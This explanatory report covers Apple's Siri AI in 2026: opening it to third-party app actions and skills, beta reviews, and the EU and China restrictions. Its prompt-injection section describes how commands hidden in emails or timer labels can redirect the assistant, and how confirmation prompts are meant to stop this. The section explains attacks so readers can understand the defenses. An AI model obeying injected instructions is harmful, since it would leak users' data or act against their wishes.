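
At a WWDC question session, a developer asked why Apple had not let apps describe their abilities in plain text files, as Claude and ChatGPT do. Apple's engineers said they chose the schemas for consistency and privacy, and that an open system would make it harder to guarantee predictable and safe behavior.

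Less than five months later, Apple adopted much of what the developer had proposed. On November 3, with the beta of iOS 27.3, it released a preview that lets any app offer Siri AI its own actions, such as checking a delivery or placing an order. *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026) collects the announcement and the reactions to it. Users often don't need to name the app. For example, if a ride-sharing app is tracking a ride, Siri AI can work out that "change the ride address" is meant for that app.

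The preview also supports skills, text files in which developers explain how to combine several actions. A restaurant app's skill could instruct Siri AI to check for a free table before asking for the guest's name. Siri AI first receives only each skill's name and a short description, and it loads the full instructions when it needs them. This keeps instructions for other tasks from filling up the limited amount of text the model can process. Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious*, called the change a substantial expansion. He wrote that Apple had to improve the software that connects the model to the apps, and that it included three skills of its own, one of them for selecting and editing text in Notes.

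Most of the developers Tsai quoted were delighted. Greg Pierce, who makes the note-taking app Drafts, had not expected the change before the next WWDC. Jordan Morgan wrote that developers had been forced to squeeze their apps "into boxes Apple picked." Anders Borum called the new approach obvious but hard, and wanted a way to offer some actions only to Siri AI, not to Shortcuts.

Levytam reported in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (2026) that developers could test the new features internally but could not submit apps that use them to the App Store until spring. In early December 2026, people using App Store apps were therefore still limited to the original domains and App Shortcuts.

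Drafts is the best-documented early adopter. In July, MacStories used Siri AI to create a note in the app, and the request took a few seconds. Some other third-party apps also seemed to work, while others did not.

### Why some developers hold back

The narrow schemas kept many developers out before November. The preview removes most of that obstacle, though an AI-written summary of a podcast, TWiT's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026), mentions a cap of about 40 actions per app. That is probably enough for most apps but could be too few for a complex one.

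Developers in Europe have less reason to do the work, because Siri AI isn't available on iPhones in the EU. Rui Carmo, quoted by Tsai, called the November announcement "vaguely insulting" for that reason. Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) also mentions daily limits and future charges for heavier use. Developers can't know how many customers will pay for more requests and how many will open the app instead once they reach the limit.

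Some companies may also stay out for commercial reasons, because an app that earns money from advertising, or from purchases people make while browsing, could lose income if Siri AI carries out requests without opening it. NowSecure argues that companies that stay out risk missing interactions with customers. It also expects developers to need significant new code and security checks, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells security testing.

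### The comparison with 2024

In 2024 Apple promised that hundreds of new actions in and across apps would arrive over the next year. By December 2026 Siri AI could act in many of Apple's own apps and in outside apps that had adopted the schemas, but support for most kinds of outside apps was not due until the spring of 2027.

Peterson's sequence with the pink coat, which ended with an edited photo in a note, is a reasonable test of Siri AI. Apple now has schemas for both photos and notes, and Niemeyer said Siri AI should handle requests such as applying a cinematic filter to a photo. The failed screenshot test was similar but harder, because the MacStories reviewer asked for two actions at once while Peterson asked for them one at a time. That failure shows that moving a picture from one action to the next was unreliable in July, but Siri AI might still complete Peterson's sequence.

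### Prompt injection

Siri AI can cause more damage if someone tricks it as it becomes able to do more. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* explains that encryption does not prevent prompt injection. Private Cloud Compute can keep Apple from reading an email, but it can't ensure that the model ignores a command hidden in that email.

Willison suspected in 2025 that prompt injection was behind Siri's delay. He describes a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Siri AI has all three. Apple's 2026 developer session *Secure your app* cites his idea and extends the third part to any action with side effects, such as deleting a file or spending money. It also calls the solution to prompt injection an "active research area," which makes Willison's explanation for the delay more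 plausible but doesn't confirm it.

The engineers distinguished two kinds of harm. An attacker can change the details of an action the user wanted, for example by having a message meant for the user's mother sent to the attacker instead. An attacker can also change the action itself, so that when a user asks for a summary of an email, the assistant opens a malicious web page and passes the email's contents to it.

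Apple's main protection is to ask the user to confirm risky actions. Each schema carries a risk rating based on what its action can do. Before running an action, the system uses the rating and the current situation to decide whether to ask. For example, Siri AI may change a private appointment without asking but request confirmation if other people are invited.

A malicious email could cause the model to write a timer label that contains further instructions. When the user later asks which timers are running, the model reads the label and may follow those instructions. The system therefore can't treat even setting a timer as always safe, although asking for confirmation every time would be tiresome.

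Siri works from the lock screen, so a thief could try to use it to read or delete data. To guard against this, Apple gives every schema a default rule on whether the user must unlock the device first. Developers can make that rule stricter but not weaker.

Apple also recommends measures that act on what the model reads. Developers can remove sensitive details before the model receives them, or mark text from outsiders as untrusted. Marking is less dependable because the model may still follow a cleverly written instruction. The engineers said they had designed Siri AI using some of the measures they described, but did not say which ones.

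Confirmations are a sensible main defense because they can work even when the model doesn't recognize an attack, but they require the user to pay attention. Someone who asked to send a message expects to confirm one and may not notice that the recipient is wrong. People who see many harmless requests also tend to approve them without reading. Pointless requests encourage this habit, as when Siri AI asked the MacStories reviewer in July to confirm copying a screenshot and then said it couldn't do it.

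The system also relies on developers to report when an app's content is shared with other people. Otherwise it treats the content as private, so a careless developer could cause Siri AI to skip a confirmation it should have requested. The custom actions introduced in November have no schema from which to take a risk rating, so Apple needs another way to judge them.

The published attack results concern an earlier system. Fox News reported that RSAC Research manipulated the on-device model behind Apple Intelligence in 76 percent of 100 tests. RSAC Research informed Apple in October 2025, and Apple strengthened the protections in iOS 26.4, before Siri AI was public. The tests did not measure how often attackers could get Siri AI, which uses newer models and confirmations, to carry out a harmful action. Apple's engineers gave no figures for this in their session.

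## What reviewers found in the beta versions, June to August 2026

Before September, people could use Siri AI only by installing a test version of iOS 27 or another of Apple's new operating systems. The public beta came out in mid-July and was equivalent to the third developer beta, according to Gizmodo. Nearly all reviewers found Siri AI far better than the old Siri, but they disagreed about how it compared with ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini app, and about whether its search of personal data worked.

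Apple's staff also demonstrated Siri AI in person at WWDC, which they had not done with the features promised in 2024. Tom's Guide's *I saw the new Siri AI in action at WWDC* called the demonstrations "very much rehearsed" and noted that Siri could be slow at certain tasks.

### The first tests, in June

Within days of the keynote, Pixel Envy tested the first developer beta with the requests that Siri's original developers had used in a 2010 demonstration, before Apple bought their company. Pixel Envy had also tried them in 2018, with poor results. This time Siri found a romantic Italian restaurant near the tester's office, which earlier versions had always failed to do, but it could not book a table. On some attempts it suggested adding the dinner to the calendar or calling the restaurant, and on others it added the dinner without asking and offered to make the call. It could not buy movie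 tickets either. Pixel Envy considered the beta better than any Siri that Apple had released and "almost as good as the original 2010 demo."

Android Authority's *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini* (2026) describes six comparisons between Google's assistant and the first beta of Siri AI on an iPhone 17 Pro. Siri AI clearly won the comparison on personal data. The tester asked whether a restaurant that an acquaintance had recommended in a text message would be open that weekend. Siri AI found the restaurant, looked up its hours and drafted an email to arrange lunch. Gemini found neither the message nor a test invitation in the tester's email, even though it had access to both. When the tester asked for help planning the day, Siri AI listed overdue tasks from a work email and recommended replying to an invitation. Gemini again found nothing in the inbox, which may mean something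 was wrong with the connection to that account.

In Android Authority's comparison, Siri and Gemini did about equally well at describing an open email and following a spoken conversation as the tester kept changing the subject. Gemini was slightly better at imitating the tester's writing style and much better at pictures. When asked to "Make me look like I'm in Tokyo," Siri put the tester in front of an office block. The last comparison was on continuing a conversation on another device. The tester didn't pick a winner, because Siri's history is available only on Apple products, while Gemini's opens in any browser. Android Authority gave no total score.

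John Velasco, a phone reviewer who had used Gemini for more than a year, was more critical. He tested a developer beta on an iPhone 17 Pro for Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI*. Siri AI used his own articles to accurately compare the efficiency of two electric cars he had reviewed. But it could not put a beach behind a car in a photo, or turn a PDF of a car's price sticker into an infographic, which the Gemini app did on the same phone. It also could not order coffee and a donut through the delivery app DoorDash, which he had done with a single command to Gemini on a Samsung phone, although the order took more than two minutes. He concluded that Siri AI was "nowhere near as robust, versatile, or capable as Google Gemini."

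Other early testers were more favorable. Joanna Stern, whose souvenir question Siri AI answered well, told her followers after a week that Siri was finally good, though the video 9to5Mac summarized also covered its mistakes. *I spent 48 hours with Siri AI on macOS Golden Gate*, a Tom's Guide test on a MacBook Air, found that Siri AI mostly worked like other chatbots but had some agentic features that were "truly impressive."

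### The reviews of July

Velasco was much more enthusiastic a few weeks later, after using the third developer beta. In Tom's Guide's *iOS 27 public beta hands-on preview* (2026), he called the new system "an absolute redemption arc," even though Siri AI still couldn't order his donuts. He had since found new uses for it. While driving a car he was testing, he dictated notes about it, and a few minutes later told Siri to go back to the note and add a detail. Siri found the right note, updated it and arranged the text under a title with bullet points. The preview covered all of iOS 27, including photo tools and faster app launches that he liked, so his change of tone doesn't show how much Siri AI had improved.

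Gizmodo's reviewer used Siri AI daily for just over a month, on an iPhone Air running the first three developer betas. He took about two weeks to learn what it could do, but after that he could not imagine using a phone without it. In his most ambitious test, he told Siri AI to find things his father liked and draft an email to his mother suggesting one for Father's Day. It found that the reviewer had considered AirPods as a gift and wrote the email, but did not follow the instruction to send it to his mother.

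Engadget's preview called Siri AI "practical but plain." Its London reviewer thought Apple had largely caught up with its rivals, but found fewer remarkable features than expected. Some of the design was also awkward. Swiping down from the top of the screen opened Siri, but that gesture already opened two other menus. The Siri app also didn't show when a picture had been attached, so the reviewer kept attaching it again.

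Christoffel (2026) gave the most positive verdict a week later, on July 23, in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, after more than a month of use. He described himself as a casual user who mostly uses AI in place of web search. He had wanted answers to general questions, a conversational interface, and the same abilities on every Apple device. None of these was among Apple's main promises in 2024, and he described hardly any specific tests, so his article is better evidence that a casual user was satisfied than that Siri AI was reliable.

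### MacStories' criticism and its defense of Apple

The MacStories reviewer, who had used Siri AI every day for a month, gave the longest list of faults. He admitted that he was hard to please, because he was used to Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had spent the first weeks trying to replace Codex with Siri AI. He thought Apple's models felt like models from two years earlier.

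His biggest complaint was inconsistency. Siri AI often replied "Uh oh, something went wrong" without explaining the problem, and a question that failed when he spoke it could succeed when he typed it a few seconds later. The errors seemed more frequent when Siri took longer to respond, so he suspected that Apple's larger server model was causing them. He couldn't check this because, unlike ChatGPT and Gemini, Siri AI doesn't show when it is reasoning for longer.

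The Siri app stuttered when the reviewer scrolled, letters appeared late as he typed, and the panel for an answer's sources was sometimes empty. He couldn't select part of a response or sort conversations into folders. When he asked what was due that day in Reminders, Siri AI listed the same tasks twice. It also cut off a list of overdue tasks, apologized when he objected, and then cut it off again. It had similar failures with notes, playlists and screenshots.

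He wrote that personal context had "literally never worked" in his examples, which overstates his own evidence, because he also found that Siri AI could reliably find recent text messages. He seems to have meant that Siri AI had never used his data to improve an answer. It did worse with older material. When he asked when the MacStories staff had taken time off the previous summer, it missed the email with the dates and found only a vague mention of a colleague resting. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, found all the dates in a minute.

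Despite all this, he expected Siri AI to be a massive success with the public. He calls Apple's approach a trickle-up strategy, in which the company starts with a simple product for ordinary people and later adds abilities for demanding users. He thought Siri AI could attract many of ChatGPT's free users because it is easier to reach, even though Apple's models were probably not as good as the one OpenAI gives them. On a trip to the Italian coast, he photographed a large ship with the camera's Siri mode and learned within about five seconds that it was the *Palinuro*, an Italian Navy training vessel. Starting a conversation in ChatGPT and uploading the picture would have taken him 20 to 30 seconds.

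TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* found Siri easier to open than Gemini. On a Google Pixel phone, the tester had to change the power button's setting before it would open Gemini, and then still had to tap another button to turn on the microphone. On the iPhone, every way of opening Siri led to the same assistant.

The trickle-up argument explains well why Siri AI lacked long-running tasks and settings for choosing a model. Apple's decision in November to let apps offer their own actions and skills also fits its prediction. But it doesn't justify most of the faults on the reviewer's list, since even someone who has never heard of Codex expects to see every overdue reminder listed once. The reviewer himself warned against assuming that ordinary people won't notice the difference between Siri AI and ChatGPT, because they can tell when an assistant is useful.

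### Everyday commands and speed

Reviewers agreed most about simple requests. Engadget's reviewer liked managing timers, stopwatches and alarms without opening the Clock app. Mayo noted in *The New Siri AI* that Siri AI usually understood a request even when dictation got some of the words wrong. A language model can often guess the intended word from the rest of the sentence.

Reviewers had different impressions of Siri AI's speed. Engadget called it faster than the old Siri. Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better?* found it "a touch slower", but not enough to be annoying. Both could be right, since Siri AI may be slower at simple commands but save time on questions that used to end in a web search. None of these reviewers timed Siri AI systematically. Velasco's published times, such as 0.53 seconds instead of 0.88 for Google Maps, measured how fast apps opened.

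### Searching personal data

Results varied most for personal data. Engadget's reviewer quickly found passport photos and pictures of nieces. When Gizmodo's reviewer asked for photos of himself with his sisters, Siri AI named both sisters and then displayed an empty black area, so the fault may have been in displaying the photos.

Siri AI had trouble with older emails for MacStories, but it used old messages to tell Gizmodo's reviewer about his girlfriend's taste in food, so the trouble doesn't seem to be general. The questions also differed in difficulty, because several old messages can support the same answer about food, while the dates of a vacation may be in only one email. After a month, unfinished indexing is a less likely explanation for MacStories' problems than for the failures of early June.

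Other companies' apps caused trouble here too. T3's *I tried Siri AI and the new Apple Intelligence* reports that Siri AI could not use a WhatsApp chat open on the screen to look for the lunch date in the calendar. The reviewer otherwise relied on Apple's own apps and acknowledged being one of the people for whom Siri AI works best. Velasco, however, could create calendar events from emails open in the Gmail app. Siri AI could do this by reading the visible text, without needing Gmail's messages in its index.

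### Web answers and pictures

Siri AI answered general questions well enough that Mayo asked it first, instead of opening ChatGPT or searching the web. Gizmodo's reviewer got a shrimp scampi recipe without having to visit a website full of ads, and a summary of a basketball player's season with a small table of statistics. But some other answers relied on websites the reviewer did not consider reputable.

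In Engadget's test, Siri AI used the camera to recognize a hexagonal pen from the Japanese retailer Muji, including the size of its nib, but it didn't recognize a cup from Ikea. It told Velasco what kind of fuel a car needed. MacStories also tried a question that required both what was on the screen and general knowledge. The reviewer had a route from Gaeta to Rome open in Maps and asked, in a mix of English and Italian, how to avoid the mountains and stay on the highway. Siri AI suggested entering the highway farther south, at Cassino or Capua, and planned a route that he found perfect.

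### Follow-up questions

In June, Velasco complained that Siri AI stumbled a lot over follow-up questions. Android Authority's tester had no such trouble that month, even when correcting requests mid-sentence. The kind of conversation may explain the difference, since Velasco made his complaint while discussing the camera and the other tester was talking about the weather and history. But MacStories' reviewer had no difficulty asking more about the *Palinuro*, first over the camera picture and later in the Siri app. Techlicious thought Siri AI's improvement was clearest in longer exchanges, but advised readers not to expect too much of its memory.

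### Actions and settings

The limits on what Siri AI could do surprised several reviewers. When Gizmodo's reviewer asked it to show how much storage was left on the phone, it explained which menus to tap instead of opening the right page in Settings. Engadget's reviewer got even less help with settings. Mayo explains that Siri AI depends on ready-made actions even in Apple's own apps and settings. On a Mac, Claude and Codex would instead move the mouse or run commands until they had finished the task.

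That explanation doesn't account for every failure. Apple lists "rotate a photo left" among the things Siri AI can do. When Gizmodo's reviewer tried it, Siri AI opened the cropping tool and told him he could rotate the picture himself.

Where the actions existed and worked, they could change people's habits. Mayo had rarely bothered to enter appointments with all their details. Now he could open a place in Maps and tell Siri to put it in his calendar for the weekend, and he was using Calendar and Reminders more than ever.

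### The only fixed list of questions

Dan Grabham, the editor of the British technology magazine Stuff, came closest to a standardized test. He had ChatGPT suggest questions, edited them, and put the same ten to two assistants for Stuff's *I asked Apple’s new Siri AI and Google Gemini*. He then repeated the exercise with OpenAI's chatbot in Stuff's *I asked Apple’s new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions*. He published the answers in full but gave no scores. Six of the questions have answers that can be checked:

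| Question | Siri AI | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer has 17 sheep and all but 9 die. How many are left? | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| A bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | 5 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Who won the 2034 World Cup? | Not yet played | Not yet played | Not yet played |
| If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines need for 100? | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
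| When do two trains meet? | 11:13:20 | About 11:13 | 11:12, then corrected to 11:13:20 |
| What does the subway from Times Square to Coney Island cost? | $2.90 | $3.00 | $2.90 |

Gemini cited an official notice about the new $3.00 fare, so the other two answers were out of date. Gemini therefore got six answers right and Siri AI five. ChatGPT got four, or five if its correction counts. Grabham did not mention the different fares. He preferred Gemini's answer to that question because it explained how to pay, but Siri AI's outdated fare was a more serious fault, since it is supposed to search the web for this kind of information. He thought Gemini did slightly better on reasoning overall.

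The other four questions were matters of judgment or taste. Grabham asked about the weather for a flight from London to Sydney. Siri AI gave a forecast for the Australian city, with a note that there was another Sydney in Nova Scotia. Gemini did not choose between them. Grabham found Siri AI more useful here and liked its shorter answers, which suit a phone.

The test is a poor measure of difficult reasoning. The bat and widget questions come from a famous psychology quiz, so their solutions probably appeared many times in all three models' training data. The test also can't show whether Siri AI improved over the summer, because Grabham evidently reused its answers from the first article in the second. They are identical, down to the forecast for "tomorrow."

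### Why the verdicts differed

Reviewers disagreed largely because they expected different things. Christoffel wanted a better Siri and a substitute for web search, and he got both. Gizmodo's reviewer felt he was back in the Stone Age whenever he picked up a phone with the old Siri. Velasco and the MacStories reviewer were disappointed because they compared Siri AI with assistants that could order food or work through a long task.

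Mayo knew what Claude and Codex could do and agreed that Siri AI was behind them, but he reached a different verdict. "Nothing it does is cutting-edge, but who cares," he wrote. He valued having a competent assistant within easy reach, and Siri AI had replaced other chatbots for his everyday use.

Expectations also can't explain why personal search worked on the first attempt for Android Authority's tester and so rarely for MacStories' reviewer. The two had different data, apps and questions, and neither published enough detail to show which mattered. Testing a common set of tasks on a phone filled with known messages would have helped, but none of these reviewers did so. Most tried each request once or twice and wrote about the memorable results. Pixel Envy tried its restaurant request several times and got two different responses, one of which a single try would have missed.

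Most of these outlets also earn money from readers interested in phones, and 9to5Mac and MacStories depend especially on interest in Apple. That gives them a reason to make each new iOS version sound important. Still, MacStories published the harshest list of faults, and Android Authority, whose readers mostly use Android, published one of the warmest reviews, so the coverage was not simply biased toward Apple. The outlets' agreement that Siri AI had greatly improved is therefore fairly strong evidence, but the individual successes and failures they reported are much weaker evidence of how often it worked.

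### What later betas fixed

The clearest improvement was in Reminders, which gave MacStories' reviewer trouble in the first two developer betas but began to work in the third, although some tasks were wrong or repeated. The controls for Siri's voice probably improved too. Android Authority reported that they did nothing in the first beta, but by mid-July Engadget's reviewer was glad to be able to adjust the voice.

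Other faults lasted longer. In the thread *Siri AI broken* (2026) on Apple's developer forum, one user reported an error that had persisted since the first beta, whatever they tried. An Apple employee asked whether the fourth beta, released on July 20, had fixed it, and requested a bug report if not. Mayo still noticed bugs later in the summer, though he already considered Siri AI good enough to release.

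Some people could not use Siri AI at all. In *iOS 27 beta 3/4*, an iPhone 15 Pro owner reported that it never activated in either version. Apple's system showed more than ten similar reports for each of two related bug reports. People in this position had nothing to review, so the published reviews leave out some of the worst experiences.

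## Why Siri AI is missing from iPhones in the European Union and from China

Apple left Siri AI out of iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 in the European Union and told developers there that they could not test their apps with it. A MacStories reviewer did use Siri AI on the Italian coast in July, so the restriction evidently doesn't depend on location alone. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that requires the largest online platforms to open certain functions to competitors. The European Commission, which enforces the law, says the decision was Apple's alone. Siri AI is also missing from China, for different reasons.

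### What the law requires

The DMA applies to companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and only to the services it has named for each. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* lists four for Apple: iOS, iPadOS, the App Store and the Safari browser. Siri is not on the list, but it uses features of iOS, and Article 6(7) requires the maker of a designated operating system to give other companies free access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use.

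Siri AI can search a user's messages, read the screen and run actions in apps. iOS doesn't let ChatGPT or Claude read someone's text messages or freely operate other companies' apps. If Apple gives Siri AI these abilities on EU iPhones, it has to offer equivalent ones to OpenAI, Anthropic and other assistant makers. The test version of iOS 27 includes a system for rival chatbots, but it probably wouldn't be enough, because it lets Siri hand over a question without giving the chatbot Siri's access to data and apps.

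The law's security exception lets a gatekeeper take measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect its system, if it can justify them. Much of the dispute is about how much this exception allows.

The Commission has not designated the operating systems of the Mac and the Vision Pro, so Apple can offer Siri AI on them in the EU without sharing anything. Siri AI on the Apple Watch requires a paired iPhone that has it, so watch owners in the EU can't use it.

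The Commission can fine a company that breaks the law up to 10 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue, or up to 20 percent for repeated infringements. For Apple, 10 percent would be almost $42 billion. Actual fines have been much smaller. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million over its App Store rules.

### Apple's argument

On the day of the keynote, Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that regulators interpret the law as requiring "nearly unlimited access to a user's device" for any AI system. According to Apple, an assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app without the user's continuing oversight. Apple would have to allow this as soon as it released Siri AI, without the protections it considers essential. It added that researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos,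 which is possible through prompt injection.

Apple's proposed solution was the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which other assistants could safely use the same features as Siri AI. Apple has published few details about it. If someone asked Claude to forward a hotel confirmation to a friend, for example, Claude with direct access would search the mailbox and send the email itself. With an intermediary, Claude would have to go through the system, which could give it only that email and ask the user to confirm the recipient. This request would appear even if Claude were following instructions that an attacker had hidden in the email.

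Apple says it offered to release Siri AI in the EU and introduce the Trusted System Agent gradually over 18 months. The Commission rejected this and, according to Apple, every other proposal. Federighi said Apple had no release date because of the regulators' "refusal to engage constructively".

Siri AI and other companies' assistants are all vulnerable to prompt injection. The other assistants add a risk that Siri AI doesn't have, because they may send personal data to servers that store it. Apple considered Siri AI's protections good enough to release it elsewhere. The main protections, risk ratings and confirmations, are part of the operating system, so Apple could presumably apply them to other assistants. On the Mac, Apple already lets Claude and Codex move the mouse and run commands with the user's permission.

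Apple has not publicly explained why it needs 18 months or why the intermediary wasn't ready. It could reply that it accepts the principle and only needs time, but the DMA's obligations have applied to iOS since March 2024, three months before Apple first promised a Siri that could read messages and operate apps.

### The Commission's argument

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded at a press conference on June 9. "Absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products in the EU," he said, as quoted in Euronews' *The EU's DMA fines, delayed features and unclear benefits* (2026). He added that Apple may not close the market or choose which AI tools Europeans use. He said Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met the EU's privacy and security standards and had asked for an exemption instead.

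Apple says the EU is holding back innovation and endangering privacy. Il Sole 24 Ore observed that the Commission, in turn, accuses Apple of doing both by trying to launch its own advanced assistant before others can compete with it.

The Commission said on its questions-and-answers page that the requested exemption would have lasted "18+ months." It called such an exemption illegal and warned that granting one might have strengthened Apple's position in an emerging market. If the 18 months had started with the release of iOS 27, other assistants might not have had full access until March 2028. By then, many iPhone owners would have had a long history of conversations in Siri and little reason to try another assistant.

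The DMA allows a few exemptions. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can suspend an obligation that would threaten a gatekeeper's economic viability in the EU. It can also grant exemptions for public health or public security. Needing more time to write software doesn't seem to fit any of these grounds, so the Commission probably had little power to approve what it understood Apple to be requesting.

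Regnier is right that the law doesn't prohibit the launch itself, but it does prohibit launching Siri AI without giving competitors equivalent access. If Apple really could not provide that access safely in 2026, it could not legally release Siri AI on the iPhone in the EU that year.

### How the Commission treated Google

The Commission was dealing with the same problem on Android. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give other AI services the same access to Android as its own assistant, Gemini. In such proceedings, the Commission has six months to decide which measures a gatekeeper must take. It doesn't rule on whether the company has broken the law, and it can't impose a fine.

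In its April draft measures, the European Commission proposed letting competing assistants carry out tasks in Android apps, such as sending an email from the user's preferred app, ordering food or sharing a photo. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, expected a binding decision by July 27. The Commission has since adopted one, which it lists on its *Interoperability* page.

The Commission's draft for Android supports part of Apple's account. Apple had said that other assistants would have to be able to send messages, make purchases and act across apps, and the draft proposed much the same for Google. But the draft doesn't show that the Commission wanted this without safeguards.

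The case also weakens Apple's claim that it had to withhold Siri AI. Google was already offering Gemini on European phones while the Commission worked out what competitors should get. *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (mobiFlip, 2026) cited Google's approach in calling Apple's reason a pretext, and argued that Apple could at least have released Siri AI without certain extras. But a release was riskier for Apple than for Google, because the Commission had already rejected Apple's plan and could have opened a non-compliance investigation, which can end in a fine.

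mobiFlip also suspected that Siri AI wasn't finished and lacked too many languages. Neither explains the difference between devices, since Apple offers the same unfinished assistant on Macs in the EU.

### Where the accounts conflict

| Question | Apple's account | The Commission's account | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Apple propose a solution? | Yes, several, including the Trusted System Agent | None that complied with the law | Apple's written proposals |
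| What were the 18 months for? | Introducing the intermediary in stages | An exemption from the law | The schedule Apple submitted |
| What must other assistants get? | Nearly unlimited access without essential protections | Access equivalent to Siri's, with the user's consent | The Commission's letters and its assessment of the intermediary |
| How much did they negotiate? | Over several months, but the regulators would not engage constructively | "A few contacts" | Minutes of the meetings |

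The second conflict may be mostly about wording. Under Apple's plan, Siri AI would have had features at launch that other assistants received only later, which Apple can call a gradual rollout and the Commission a temporary exemption.

The first is harder to resolve, partly because the Commission has worded its claim in different ways. At the press conference, Regnier said that Apple "simply made a request" for an exemption instead of looking for a solution. Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* reports a spokesperson's statement that Apple had not developed proposals for "DMA compliant" solutions. This statement leaves open whether Apple submitted a detailed proposal that the Commission considered illegal. Regnier's version was misleading if Apple did so, while Apple's was misleading if the Trusted System Agent was little more than a name and a schedule.

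Regnier used the phrase "a few contacts" in remarks transcribed in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*. The phrase doesn't strictly contradict Apple, because a few meetings can be spread over several months, but it suggests much less intensive negotiations.

On the day of the press conference, a member of the public asked the Commission for its correspondence with Apple since September 2025, the minutes of their meetings and any assessment of the Trusted System Agent (Biehler, 2026, *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*). The Commission extended its deadline to July 22 because several departments held relevant documents, then refused the request. Apple could publish its own proposals without details that would help an attacker, but it had apparently not done so by early December.

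### Earlier disputes and outside criticism

Apple has withheld features from the EU before. In June 2024 it said uncertainty about the DMA would keep three new features out of the EU that year, including Apple Intelligence. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's competition chief, called this an open declaration that Apple's AI was "another way of disabling competition," according to Macfarlanes' *Digital Markets Act casts uncertainty over EU launch of Apple Intelligence*. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones the following spring, with iOS 18.4. Some other features Apple postponed in 2024 are still missing, according to Mitchell (2026), *Siri AI Delayed Indefinitely in the EU for iOS 27*.

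In February 2024 Apple also announced that it would stop European users from placing web apps on the iPhone's home screen, citing security and privacy. It reversed the decision two weeks later, after talks with the Commission, which says the law never required the removal. The reversal is a reason to be skeptical when Apple says security leaves it no choice. But in that case Apple only had to keep an existing feature, whereas it has to build safe access for other assistants.

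Critics of the DMA saw the delay as a failure of the law. Dirk Auer of the International Center for Law & Economics argued in *Apple’s EU Siri AI Delay Shows DMA Reducing Competition, Auer Says* (2026) that it was producing less competition instead of more. He has a point in the short term, because Article 6(7) requires Apple to share only what it gives its own services. As long as Apple withholds Siri AI, other assistants don't get those abilities on European iPhones either, so users there lose Apple's new product without gaining a more capable ChatGPT or Claude. The Commission is betting that they will eventually get both, but that bet looks worse the longer Apple holds out.

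*Siri AI* (Szczepanski, 2026) raised a more basic problem: lawmakers designed the DMA before AI agents could act for users using their personal data. The EU adopted the law in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law does name virtual assistants as a type of service that the Commission can designate. But sharing a phone's wireless connection with another company's headphones is much less dangerous than letting another company's software read and send a person's mail. The security exception is flexible enough to cover this greater risk, if the two sides can agree on what is strictly necessary.

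### From the June call to December

Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president for technology, discussed the dispute in a video call on June 30. A Commission spokesperson called the talks constructive, according to Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*. Neither side announced a result, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, concluded that the two had probably agreed on very little.

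The argument intensified again in August. Gruber published a sharply critical post on the 17th, and a day later Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, compared Apple's account with the Commission's questions-and-answers page. Lefebvre found that the two accounts were rather different, but also that Apple's argument was based on a real obligation. On its page, the Commission promised to keep discussing a safe and compliant solution with Apple.

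iOS 27 came out in September without Siri AI in the EU. On October 5, Heute's *Apple-KI* (2026) reported that the negotiations were stalling. Eight days later Apple introduced new products and changed its tone. It now said that it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward, as mobiFlip's *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (2026) noted. In June it had accused the regulators of refusing to do exactly that.

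The dispute had also begun to affect which devices Apple sells in Europe. Apple did not sell HomeView, a tablet with a speaker released in October, in the EU, and mobiFlip linked this to the absence of Siri AI. According to *Siri AI* (Nicolas, 2026), the assistant remained blocked on European iPhones and iPads when Apple added languages, including French and Spanish, with iOS 27.2 later that month.

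In early November, mobiFlip described the outlook as apparently "optimistic." That fits Apple's softer wording but is weak evidence that a release is near. By early December, neither side had announced an agreement, and the Commission had apparently not opened a formal proceeding about Siri AI. The two specification proceedings it lists for Apple concern connected devices and how Apple handles access requests.

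### China

Apple cited different regulatory and infrastructure problems in China, according to Mitchell. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules hold the provider responsible for what the service produces, including politically sensitive answers.

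Google's involvement makes approval harder. Google closed its search engine in mainland China in 2010, and the authorities block most of its services. They are not known to have approved any foreign company's model for public use. Apple could argue that the models behind Siri AI are its own, but it has said publicly that it built them with Google.

Another obstacle in China is that Cloud Pro runs in Google's data centers, and Google has none on the mainland. Requests would therefore have to leave the country, and Chinese law restricts the export of personal data. Siri AI's answers from the web would also have to comply with Chinese censorship. Because Apple promises that nobody can read requests on its servers, it would probably have to build the filtering into Private Cloud Compute.

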